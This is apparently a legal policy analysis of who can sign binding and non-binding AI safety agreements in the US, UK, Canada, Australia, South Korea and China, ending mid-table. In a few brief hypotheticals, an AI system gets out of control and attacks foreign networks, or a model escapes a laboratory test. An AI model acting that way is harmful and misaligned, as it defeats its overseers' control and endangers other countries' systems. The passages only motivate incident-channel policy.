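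Presidents now seldom submit international agreements to the Senate as treaties. By one count in the draft Restatement, the federal government made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first 50 years under the Constitution. From 1939 to 1989, it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements.

Most executive agreements have some support from Congress, given by ordinary majorities in both houses. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains that Congress can authorise a type of agreement in advance, approve a finished text or do both. Under some statutes, the president must send Congress the text and wait. Some of these statutes let the agreement take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, while others require Congress to pass a law approving it.

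The CLOUD Act of 2018 would be a useful model for AI. It authorises agreements that help foreign police obtain electronic data from American companies, but only with countries whose laws strongly protect privacy and civil liberties. Congress could similarly authorise agreements on sharing AI test results with countries that protect model weights from theft. If the same law required developers to run the tests, the president could promise foreign partners that they would happen.

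Authorisation is often much less explicit. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the State Department relied on statutes more than on any other authority in its published reports, and that some of those statutes did not mention international agreements. For an agreement with Canada on flood control in the Columbia River basin, the department cited an existing treaty and a law that provided the money. Government lawyers could try to use a law that funds AI research in the same way. Such a law might support a binding agreement to pay for joint experiments, but it would hardly support one that obliged companies to test their models.

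An earlier treaty can also authorize an executive agreement. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement on criminal trials of American soldiers in Japan, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements. The United States has not ratified an AI treaty that could provide such authority.

The president can make a sole executive agreement without a statute or treaty behind it. A study cited in the draft Restatement found that only 5.5 percent of agreements between 1946 and 1972 relied solely on executive authority, while 88.3 percent relied at least partly on statutes. Recent sole executive agreements include those with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information and one with Ecuador on the status of American forces.

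The Cold War hotline is the obvious precedent for a US commitment on AI safety. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum of understanding on a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and an annex specified the equipment and cable route. A president could make a similar binding agreement with China today, in which each side promises to warn the other within an hour if one of its AI systems gets out of control and attacks foreign networks. The duty would fall on the government, which could meet it without a new law if it knew about the incident.

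The requirements are lighter still for non-binding arrangements. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department had cited only Article II as legal authority for every such instrument it reported through October 2025. The department reasons that the president represents the country abroad and can decide how the executive branch conducts diplomacy. That authority is enough for a joint statement on AI testing, but it doesn't give the government any extra power over the companies that build the models.

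### Claims of inherent power

Presidents who want more room to act alone often cite *United States v Curtiss-Wright* (1936). In 1934 Congress allowed President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. He imposed the ban, and prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given away too much of its power.

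The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice George Sutherland also wrote that the federal government's power over foreign affairs did not depend on specific grants in the Constitution, and called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. This claim of inherent power was unnecessary to the decision, because Congress had authorised the ban.

The Court took a narrower view in *Zivotofsky v Kerry* (2015). A 2002 statute let Americans born in Jerusalem ask for their passports to give Israel as their place of birth. The State Department refused these requests because presidents had taken no position on who had sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states and governments, and that Congress cannot require a passport to contradict the president's decision on recognition.

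Relying on *Curtiss-Wright*, the government had made the broader claim that the president had exclusive authority over diplomatic relations generally. The Court declined to decide that claim and pointed out that the 1936 case had concerned a power Congress had delegated. The ruling leaves the president a strong claim to choose whom American officials talk to about AI and what they say. It gives the president little support for overriding a statute on AI testing, because an agreement on testing does not involve recognising a government.

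### When Congress has said nothing

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson divided presidential actions into three categories, which courts still use:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. Presidential power is then at its strongest.
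2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on circumstances.
3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. The president can then win only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

An AI agreement made under a law like the CLOUD Act would be in the first category. A binding promise to warn China about AI incidents, with no statute on the subject, would be in the second, although the hotline precedent would support it.

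The third category could matter for military AI. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a Senate-approved treaty or further legislation for commitments that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. When President Richard Nixon agreed to temporary limits on strategic missiles in 1972, Congress approved the agreement by joint resolution. A binding ban on certain autonomous weapons might well need the same approval. A president could argue that the requirement covers only action taken under statutes, not under the president's constitutional powers, but this would carry considerable legal risk.

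Suppose a president promised Britain that American companies would have all frontier models tested, then ordered the companies to comply without authority from Congress. The order would look a lot like the steel seizure, in which a president also acted against private firms at home without that authority. The promise to Britain would probably not make the order lawful.

The president's best precedent would be *Dames & Moore v Regan* (1981). In January of that year, the United States and Iran agreed on terms for releasing the American hostages in Tehran. President Jimmy Carter promised to end American lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal, and President Ronald Reagan kept that promise. Dames & Moore, an engineering company suing Iran for more than $3 million, challenged the measures.

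The Court found a statute that let the president cancel court orders freezing Iranian assets, but none that let him suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because presidents had settled American claims against foreign governments by executive agreement since the eighteenth century and Congress had repeatedly accepted this. In 1949, for example, Congress set up a procedure for distributing the settlement money. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and did not give the president a general power to settle claims.

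AI has no comparable history. Governments have been making AI safety agreements for about three years, and American presidents have no practice of using them to impose duties on developers. Congress's failure to pass several testing bills does not amount to accepting that the president can achieve the same result by agreement.

### What the testing centre can do abroad

CAISI, the American testing centre, depends on the powers of NIST and the Commerce Department. NIST's founding statute allows it to cooperate with foreign governments and international organisations on standard practices and voluntary standards, and to make research arrangements. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added work on AI standards and on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

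These statutes clearly allow CAISI to compare test methods with the British institute or run a joint experiment with it. They don't let CAISI order a developer to provide a model, so it can't promise a foreign institute that one will. CAISI may also need a developer's permission before sending test details to the British institute, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority.

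The centre's rank within the government also matters. When the American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the memorandum for the United States. If a foreign government is offered a more ambitious text signed only by CAISI's director, it should ask whether the Commerce and State departments have approved it.

For a binding agreement, that approval normally comes through the Circular 175 procedure, which the State Department introduced in 1955. An agency asks the Secretary of State, or an official acting for the Secretary, for authorisation to negotiate or conclude the agreement. The request normally includes any draft text and a legal memorandum identifying the authority for the agreement.

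Officials also use the procedure to decide whether a text should go to the Senate as a treaty. They consider factors such as whether it creates commitments or risks for the whole nation, is meant to affect state laws or can work without new legislation, and which form Congress prefers. An agreement to pool test questions raises few of these concerns, but a promise of compulsory testing raises most of them, particularly since some states already have frontier AI laws.

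### What Congress must be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires agencies to consult the Secretary of State before they conclude a binding agreement. It also requires the Secretary to send Congress the text of executive agreements, originally within 60 days of their entry into force. Under 2022 amendments, the Secretary now reports monthly on the agreements that officials signed or finalised in the previous month, including those not yet in force, and must explain the legal authority for each.

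The amendments also added "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. The State Department considers, for example, how important the instrument is to relations with another country, whether it affects people's rights in the United States and whether carrying it out would require changing American law. A memorandum that only sets up staff exchanges between AI institutes would probably not qualify on this ground.

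An instrument can also qualify if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to ask about arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary then submitted the diplomatic notes in the State Department's report for May.

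The Act has two important gaps. The definition excludes non-binding instruments that rely on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Act also requires officials to write down the substance of oral binding agreements, but does not expressly require this for oral non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to clarify this point.

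### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the order gave the administration something to bring to talks with China. American officials can explain the framework to other governments and offer to compare methods, but the order imposes no testing duty, so they cannot use it to guarantee that a company will take part.

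The government has put more pressure on companies than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Because export controls rest on statutes, a president may have some authority to promise that the United States will hold back a dangerous model. That authority probably doesn't extend to a general duty to test. Congress wrote the controls mainly to keep sensitive technology from reaching foreigners, so a developer selling a model only to Americans could argue that they don't apply.

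Such a developer would also be well placed to sue. *The Iran Deal*, an Executive Functions essay on presidential power, notes that courts often avoid foreign policy disputes but sometimes rule against a president who reads a statute aggressively, as they did in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case that Trump lost.

### The September incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The official American account is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes three of its sentences on AI. According to these, the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

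CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes China's own account as a one-page statement with few details that also announced a planned memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between the two militaries. Neither government announced a similar memorandum for the AI channel.

The United States and China don't seem to have published a joint text on AI, so a lawyer has only their separate summaries to work with. These leave out nearly everything an operator would need to know about the planned channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the summit, notes that the channel had no start date and that nobody had explained which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. By contrast, the 1963 memorandum on the US-Soviet hotline settled the practical details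 before the link opened.

On this evidence, the September understanding is probably non-binding. Trump clearly had the authority to agree to it, and the government does not need an AI statute to answer a call from Beijing. He also made clear that he had not promised to slow American development, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its technology to China.

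If officials have put the dialogue and the channel in writing, the arrangement seems important enough to relations with China to count as a qualifying non-binding instrument. The State Department would then have to send the text to Congress and publish information about its legal authority within 120 days of the instrument becoming operative. Even if it became operative on the day the White House announced it, the deadline would not fall until late January 2027, so the absence of a published report in early December proves very little.

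### The November understanding on military AI

The evidence for the November commitment is weaker. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding to CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

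These are different promises. Suppose a general approved an air campaign and then let an AI system choose every target. This would comply with the second version, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it would probably breach the first, because the system would be making military decisions without a human.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a statement that Joe Biden and Xi had both affirmed a narrower point, the need for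 human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

A confidential text on military AI may exist. If none does, a foreign adviser should treat the November understanding as Bessent's account of a conversation and not quote either version as an agreed term.

Trump did not need Congress to make this understanding or carry it out. As commander in chief, he can order American forces to keep a human involved in their decisions, and a later president can change the order. Congress might never receive a text. If the two leaders meant to be bound, the Case-Zablocki Act would require the State Department to put the substance of their agreement in writing. If they did not, the understanding might fall into both gaps in the Act, because it seems to be oral and the armed forces would carry it out. A letter from a committee chair might not change that, since the military exemption applies to the whole definition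 of a qualifying instrument.

### Proposals for a firmer agreement with China

Two days before the leaders met in Washington, Representatives Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent, announced a bill on AI safety coordination with China. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, the bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards, covering model testing, independent audits and incident reporting. The talks would focus on loss of human control, alignment failures, major cyber threats and AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

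The bill would also authorise $100 million for the testing centre, under its earlier name, to develop common testing and verification standards with outside experts. It would remove legal barriers to narrowly defined talks between American and Chinese specialists, but prohibit participants from sharing companies' intellectual property, sensitive security information or anything that could help others copy American models. The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress every month on talks still in progress, whereas Case-Zablocki reports generally arrive after officials have finalised a text.

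The order to negotiate is the constitutionally weakest part. In the 1990s a federal appeals court refused to enforce a statute requiring the Secretary of State to start talks on protecting sea turtles, holding that the requirement violated the separation of powers. The Justice Department takes a similar view of laws that dictate the timing, scope or aims of negotiations. As the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress has continued to pass such laws, and presidents have sometimes signed them while saying they would treat the instructions as optional.

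Congress has much firmer control over money than over negotiations, so the centre's funding should survive even if a president ignored the order to negotiate. The bill would probably be safer if it authorised talks and offered a quick vote on any agreement that met Congress's conditions. Even then, an agreement on testing would need a law requiring developers to test.

Other proposals would create more of the domestic power that a president now lacks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill, still in committee in late November, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. If it became law, a president could more credibly promise China that the United States would stop an American system that was attacking Chinese networks. The promise would need an exception, however, for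 an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory test. The bill might not cover such a model, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 Senate colleagues wrote to Trump on 23 September asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China. Their letter, quoted in the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, calls for standards on developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verifying compliance. A formal agreement could take any of the three binding routes. If the president chose a treaty, these 17 senators would need about 50 more to vote with them.

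In October, Cantwell proposed domestic rules as well. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* describes her framework, under which NIST would develop safety requirements for advanced systems and developers would need independent audits before release. The framework also included a secure crisis channel with China, which Trump and Xi had already agreed on in outline. If Congress enacted the audit requirement, American negotiators could promise pre-release audits and cite the law requiring them.

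Some experts want the United States and China to go beyond testing. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A president could agree to restrain the government's own systems, but binding limits on what private laboratories may build would almost certainly need congressional approval.

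### Should presidents make these commitments alone?

Executive Functions accepts that most of Trump's foreign policy actions are lawful but objects that one person decides too much and that commitments made this way tend not to last. Barack Obama's administration spent 20 months negotiating a non-binding nuclear deal with Iran, and Trump abandoned it about two and a half years after it took effect. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned.

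In *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009), Hathaway argued that a president who needs Congress's approval may be a stronger negotiator than one who can act alone. If Chinese officials know that Congress would reject a demand to share model weights, for example, the president can refuse it more convincingly. Hathaway also argued that one branch of government should not be able to make law on so many subjects by itself, especially since second-term presidents never face the voters again.

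Hathaway uses "alone" broadly, to include agreements that rely on old and often vague statutes. She estimated that these make up about 80 percent of American international commitments. Congress has formally authorised them but usually has no further part in them. She proposed letting the executive keep making regulatory agreements, provided it published them for comment before they became law, and sending other agreements to Congress. Technical agreements between AI bodies would suit the publication and comment procedure well, apart from any details that could help attackers.

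Defenders of presidential power emphasise speed and flexibility. The US government told the International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments let countries record political commitments and cooperate with few procedural requirements. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can block one that most of the Senate and the public support. Defenders also argue that Congress can object, for example by refusing to fund an agreement or passing a law against it. This argument is rather weak in practice, because the president can veto the law.

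The case for acting alone is persuasive for an incident channel, because governments may need one soon, it takes away no one's rights, and closing it later would do limited harm. The critics have the better argument about testing duties or limits on development. Those would impose large costs on American companies, and China would have little reason to accept years of similar limits if the next president could quickly drop the American promise.

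Congress's approval would not fully solve that problem. Presidents often claim the power to leave agreements without asking Congress, and Trump has withdrawn from the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. A testing law that Congress passed alongside an AI agreement would be harder to undo, because a president who left the agreement would still need Congress to repeal the law.

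## Who can sign in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, South Korea and China

British ministers are freer to make treaties than an American president. They can negotiate, sign and usually ratify a binding AI agreement without winning a vote in Parliament, and British law does not require an AI statute first. But, like a president, they need legislation to make companies obey the agreement. Canada and Australia inherited much the same system. In South Korea the National Assembly must consent to the more important treaties, and in China the procedure depends partly on whether the state, the government or a single department makes the agreement.

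### The power to make treaties in Britain

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch personally and that ministers now exercise for the Crown. Lexis+'s *United Kingdom Treaty-Making and Scrutiny* gives the orthodox view that ministers need no authority from Parliament to make or end a treaty. American presidents sometimes claim a similar inherent power, but British courts accept this one, and Parliament can limit or abolish it by statute.

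The minister responsible for AI cannot use this power alone. Under *UK Treaties*, the Foreign Office (FCDO) guidance for other departments, the Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding treaties even when another department leads the negotiations. Foreign Office lawyers must have a chance to comment on every draft. Signatories other than the prime minister and the Foreign Secretary normally need full powers, a formal document authorising them to sign for the state. A Foreign Office minister told MPs that ministers and ambassadors sign most British treaties this way (Hansard, 1998). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, could therefore sign a binding treaty on model testing, but only with full powers from the Foreign Office.

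Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty without having an AI law, on the day the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Parliament's formal role begins after signature, when the government wants to ratify.

### The 21-day procedure

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* turned a parliamentary convention, the Ponsonby Rule, into law. Before ratifying a treaty, a minister must publish it and lay it before both Houses with a memorandum explaining its provisions and the reasons for ratifying it. The government can ratify the treaty if 21 sitting days pass without either House resolving against ratification. A sitting day is one on which both Houses sit, so the period usually lasts more than a month, and longer if there is a recess.

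If the House of Commons objects, the minister can lay a statement explaining why the government should ratify anyway. This starts another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. If only the House of Lords objects, the statement is enough for the government to ratify. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* notes that the Commons could delay a treaty indefinitely by repeatedly objecting, but the government has no duty to provide time for a debate within the 21 days. A government with a majority can therefore expect to ratify most of its treaties without a vote.

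In exceptional cases, a minister can ratify a treaty without following the procedure, unless either House has already objected. The minister must then give Parliament the text and an explanation as soon as practicable. An agreement on containing a runaway AI system might qualify during a crisis, but it would be hard to call a long-planned treaty on testing exceptional.

The Act's definitions leave larger gaps. It defines ratification as depositing or delivering a formal instrument, or notifying the other side that domestic procedures are complete. This does not include signature, so a treaty that binds on signature alone, like the memorandum between Kenya and Somalia, falls outside the 21-day rule. The Act also excludes decisions made under an existing treaty unless they amend or replace it. If an AI treaty let a committee of its parties decide which models need testing, it could probably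 extend the duty to many more models without the government having to lay anything before Parliament. Germany had a similar worry about the EU's rail convention.

Non-binding texts fall outside the procedure because the Act defines a treaty as a written agreement binding under international law. The government need not tell Parliament about a memorandum of understanding, even one that commits it to spending money, and MPs have no established way to debate one. In a written answer of 28 April, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Treaties* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman said the government treats memoranda like other expressions of its policy. It may bring them to Parliament's attention if they raise questions of public importance, but keeps some confidential because of their content or the wishes of other signatories.

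This seems reasonable for staff exchanges between AI institutes, but it is harder to defend for a text that settles national policy on frontier models. The European Commission needs the Council's approval for such a text even if it creates no legal obligations, whereas British ministers need only agree among themselves.

### *Miller* and the limits of the prerogative

Ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law. The leading modern case is *Miller* (2017). After the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, the government planned to use the prerogative to give the EU formal notice that the UK was leaving. Gina Miller argued that giving notice required an Act of Parliament, because the European Communities Act 1972 had made EU law part of domestic law and leaving would remove rights that people had under it.

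The Supreme Court agreed with her by eight votes to three. The dissenting judges also accepted that the prerogative cannot change domestic law, so this rule, which is the one that matters for AI agreements, is more secure than the divided vote suggests. They dissented because they thought the 1972 Act gave effect only to whatever obligations Britain had under the EU treaties at any given time, so ending those obligations would not change the Act.

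*Miller* does not stop ministers from ratifying an AI treaty before Parliament has passed an AI law. The 1972 Act brought EU law into domestic law automatically, and no statute would do the same for a treaty on testing. But because Britain is a dualist state, ratification would give ministers no new power over developers. They would need authority from an Act to order Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to hand over its next model.

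To avoid this problem, the Foreign Office normally wants any necessary legislation in place before ratification. The UK Parliament's guide describes this as a practice with exceptions, so it is not a legal condition, but advisers should plan for it in most cases.

British ministers want common safeguards agreed during the country's G20 presidency in 2027 before they introduce dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit that November. His proposals include incident reporting by developers and checks by independent experts. The government does not seem to have said whether the compact would be binding.

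If the compact were non-binding, Burnham could sign it in Manchester without Parliament's formal involvement. A binding compact that needed ratification would take longer. Even if ministers laid it before Parliament the day after the summit, the Christmas recess would probably extend the required 21 sitting days into January 2028. Passing the law needed to make companies accept independent checks would take longer still.

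Ministers have resisted passing that law unilaterally. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that Britain could lose access to models made in the United States and China if it forces developers to allow independent testing. A binding compact would require much the same British law, so negotiating first would only postpone his objection. The objection would be weaker if Washington accepted the same duty, because American companies would then gain little by withholding their models from Britain. So far this looks unlikely, since President Trump has publicly dismissed the need for international guardrails.

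### The AI Security Institute's authority

In July the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute was easy to move partly because no statute fixed its place in government.

British officials generally act with their ministers' authority. In *Carltona* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that civil servants may exercise a minister's statutory powers in the minister's name, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Similarly, if the institute's director signs a plan for joint tests with Canada's institute, the director acts for the government. The institute adds technical knowledge but no legal authority. For the same reason, its memorandum with Australia should survive the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, although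 Narayan signed it when the institute still belonged to its old department.

The institute's international work is growing without any change in its legal status. Burnham is offering its expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The institute is also expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). It needs no statute to propose standards, but it has no power to commit Britain to adopting them.

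No bill now before Parliament appears to give the institute statutory functions abroad. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted that the legislative programme announced in May did not include an AI bill. The closest is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs were still debating in late November. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the institute. One, in a list published by UK Parliament, would name the institute alongside an existing regulator in a clause on digital service providers. That would give it a legal role at home but would not let it make agreements with foreign governments.

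The government's own amendments to the bill matter more, because they could change what ministers can credibly promise. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, if an essential service such as an energy company relied on those models. Smith opposes the clause and reads it broadly. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller works at HelmGuard, a company that monitors AI agents, and thinks the bill does too little. If Smith is right, Britain could soon promise foreign partners some compulsory testing, though only of models used in essential services. If Miller is right, it could promise little more than information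 about incidents.

The bill may also limit which partners receive information. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government wants to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Canada and Australia. South Korea is not included. Before British officials promise to share AI incident reports with South Korea, they should check whether the final Act allows it.

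The Commons business committee wants a full AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the committee would let a new regulator require independent checks and halt deployment, while the institute would provide technical evidence. If ministers accepted this, a foreign government that wanted a firm British promise on testing would have to rely on the regulator to enforce it, but would probably still discuss the tests themselves with the institute.

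A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would prohibit artificial superintelligence in Britain and calls on the UK to lead an international coalition to ban it everywhere, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The bill has no government backing and is unlikely to pass. But Parliament could lawfully order ministers to negotiate, whereas American courts and presidents doubt that Congress has this power. In 2019 Parliament passed an Act requiring Boris Johnson to ask the EU to delay Brexit, and he sent the request without signing it.

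### Canada and Australia

Canada's federal cabinet also makes treaties under the prerogative. Since 2008 its policy has been to table them in the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days before ratifying them. Members can debate and vote on a treaty, but the vote does not bind the government, and the cabinet can make exceptions because the policy is not a statute. Under the policy, the cabinet is also meant to wait for Parliament to pass any necessary legislation before ratifying. Mark Carney's government could therefore sign a treaty with Britain on compulsory testing now, but would normally wait for a testing law before ratifying it. Some of that law might have to come from the provinces, because a treaty does not give the federal parliament power over provincial subjects.

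Officials can sign non-binding texts, as they did with the Australia-Canada memorandum in March. In the version published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary, signed for the Australian department. Samir Chhabra, a director-general, signed for the Department of Industry of Canada on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, a senior official there who was also executive director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The text names the Canadian department, not the institute, as the participant.

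In Australia, the power to make treaties is part of the executive power in section 61 of the constitution. The government normally tables a treaty in both houses for at least 15 sitting days, or 20 for a major treaty, before taking the step that makes it binding. A joint parliamentary committee examines the treaty and the government's analysis of how it serves the national interest. The government introduced these arrangements in 1996 after complaints that Parliament heard about treaties too late. They are government policy, as in Canada, so missing a deadline would cause political trouble but would not invalidate the treaty.

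Australia controls non-binding texts more tightly than one would expect from its treaty procedure alone. Under the foreign ministry (DFAT) document *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, government agencies may negotiate such texts themselves but must have the ministry's treaty lawyers clear every one before signature. The lawyers remove treaty language, including the word "agreement".

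The guidance comes with a model memorandum, whose clause on legal status matches the one in the Australia-Canada text almost word for word. This makes it more likely that Australia's unpublished memorandum with Britain has the same disclaimer, since it should have gone through the same clearance two months later. The guidance also explains why the Australian ministers called that memorandum an "arrangement".

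The Australian institute was not yet fully established when Narayan and Andrew Charlton signed the memorandum in May. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' overview of the text describes the institute as "currently being established". This caused no legal difficulty because the authority to sign came from the government, not the institute.

### South Korea

Under South Korea's constitution, the president concludes and ratifies treaties after the cabinet has deliberated on them. Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties on mutual assistance or security, important international organisations, friendship, trade and navigation, restrictions on sovereignty, peace, major financial burdens on the state or the people, and legislative matters. The list is long because a treaty that Korea has properly concluded has the same effect as domestic law, so a president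 could legislate by treaty if the Assembly's consent were not required.

An agreement to exchange research on AI safety would probably fall outside the list. A treaty requiring developers to test every frontier model would almost certainly need consent, because it would concern legislative matters and might impose heavy costs on companies.

South Korea is the only one of these five countries with a general AI statute. The AI Framework Act, also translated as the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires the government to follow international developments in AI and promote cooperation with other countries, and it makes international exchange and cooperation on AI safety one of the safety institute's functions. The Korean institute therefore has a statutory basis for its international work, which its British counterpart lacks. The research institute that houses it is a separate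 legal entity and so can make contracts in its own name, but neither this status nor the statutory basis gives it the power to make treaties.

In South Korea, legislating first makes later commitments easier to some extent. Korean lawyers usually treat a treaty as raising legislative matters if carrying it out requires a new or amended statute. The Act already requires some developers to assess and manage risks, so the president could argue that a treaty repeating those duties needs no consent on that ground. The argument would fail for a treaty requiring compulsory testing, because the Act's duty on testing is too weak.

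Even in Korea, the first international commitments came before the law. The government hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and joined the summit's non-binding declaration seven months before the National Assembly passed the Act.

### China

Article 4 of China's 1990 treaty law lets the country make agreements in the name of the People's Republic, its government or a governmental department (LexisNexis China, *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure*). The State Council, China's central government, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. These include political treaties and any treaty that conflicts with Chinese legislation.

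A Chinese government department can decide to make an agreement within its own responsibilities, sometimes after consulting the Foreign Ministry. If the agreement raises major issues or affects another department's work, it must go to the State Council. Rules in force since January 2023 added a requirement that treaties involving vital national interests, including security, be reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee before they are concluded, according to an official State Council summary.

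Under Article 4 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure* (official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the People's Republic itself makes the agreements that a ministry signs in its own name. A foreign lawyer may mistake such an agreement for a mere administrative arrangement. The signing ministry keeps the signed original of its own bilateral agreement, while the Foreign Ministry registers China's treaties and agreements with the UN. If Australia's industry department wanted a text on AI testing with a Chinese ministry to be non-binding, it would do well to insist on the disclaimer in its model memorandum.

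The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Science and Technology could clearly make agreements in their own names, because both are departments under the State Council with AI in their remits. An agreement to exchange methods for testing industrial AI systems would suit either. It is less certain whether the Cyberspace Administration of China could sign in its own name. It leads the regulation of public chatbots but is also an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee, so a foreign partner should ask in whose name it is signing.

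The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, almost certainly cannot use the departmental route because it is a network of research institutions, not a department. It can arrange joint research but cannot make a treaty for China. A binding version of the incident channel that Xi and Trump discussed in September would probably be too important for one department to sign, since it would involve national security and several ministries.

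None of the five countries requires an AI law before its government can sign a binding agreement.

| | Who signs | Whose approval a binding text needs | Is earlier AI legislation a legal condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister, the Foreign Secretary or someone with full powers | No vote in favour, but either House can object within 21 sitting days and the Commons can keep blocking ratification | No, though the government usually legislates before ratifying |
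| Canada | A minister or official whom the government authorises | The cabinet, which by policy first tables the treaty in the House of Commons for 21 sitting days | No, though by policy any necessary legislation comes before ratification |
| Australia | A minister or official whom the government authorises | The executive, which by policy first tables the treaty in both houses for 15 or 20 sitting days | No, though the government usually legislates before ratifying |
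| South Korea | The president or an authorised representative | The president after cabinet deliberation, and the National Assembly for the treaties listed in Article 60 | No, though an existing law can remove one reason for needing the Assembly's consent |
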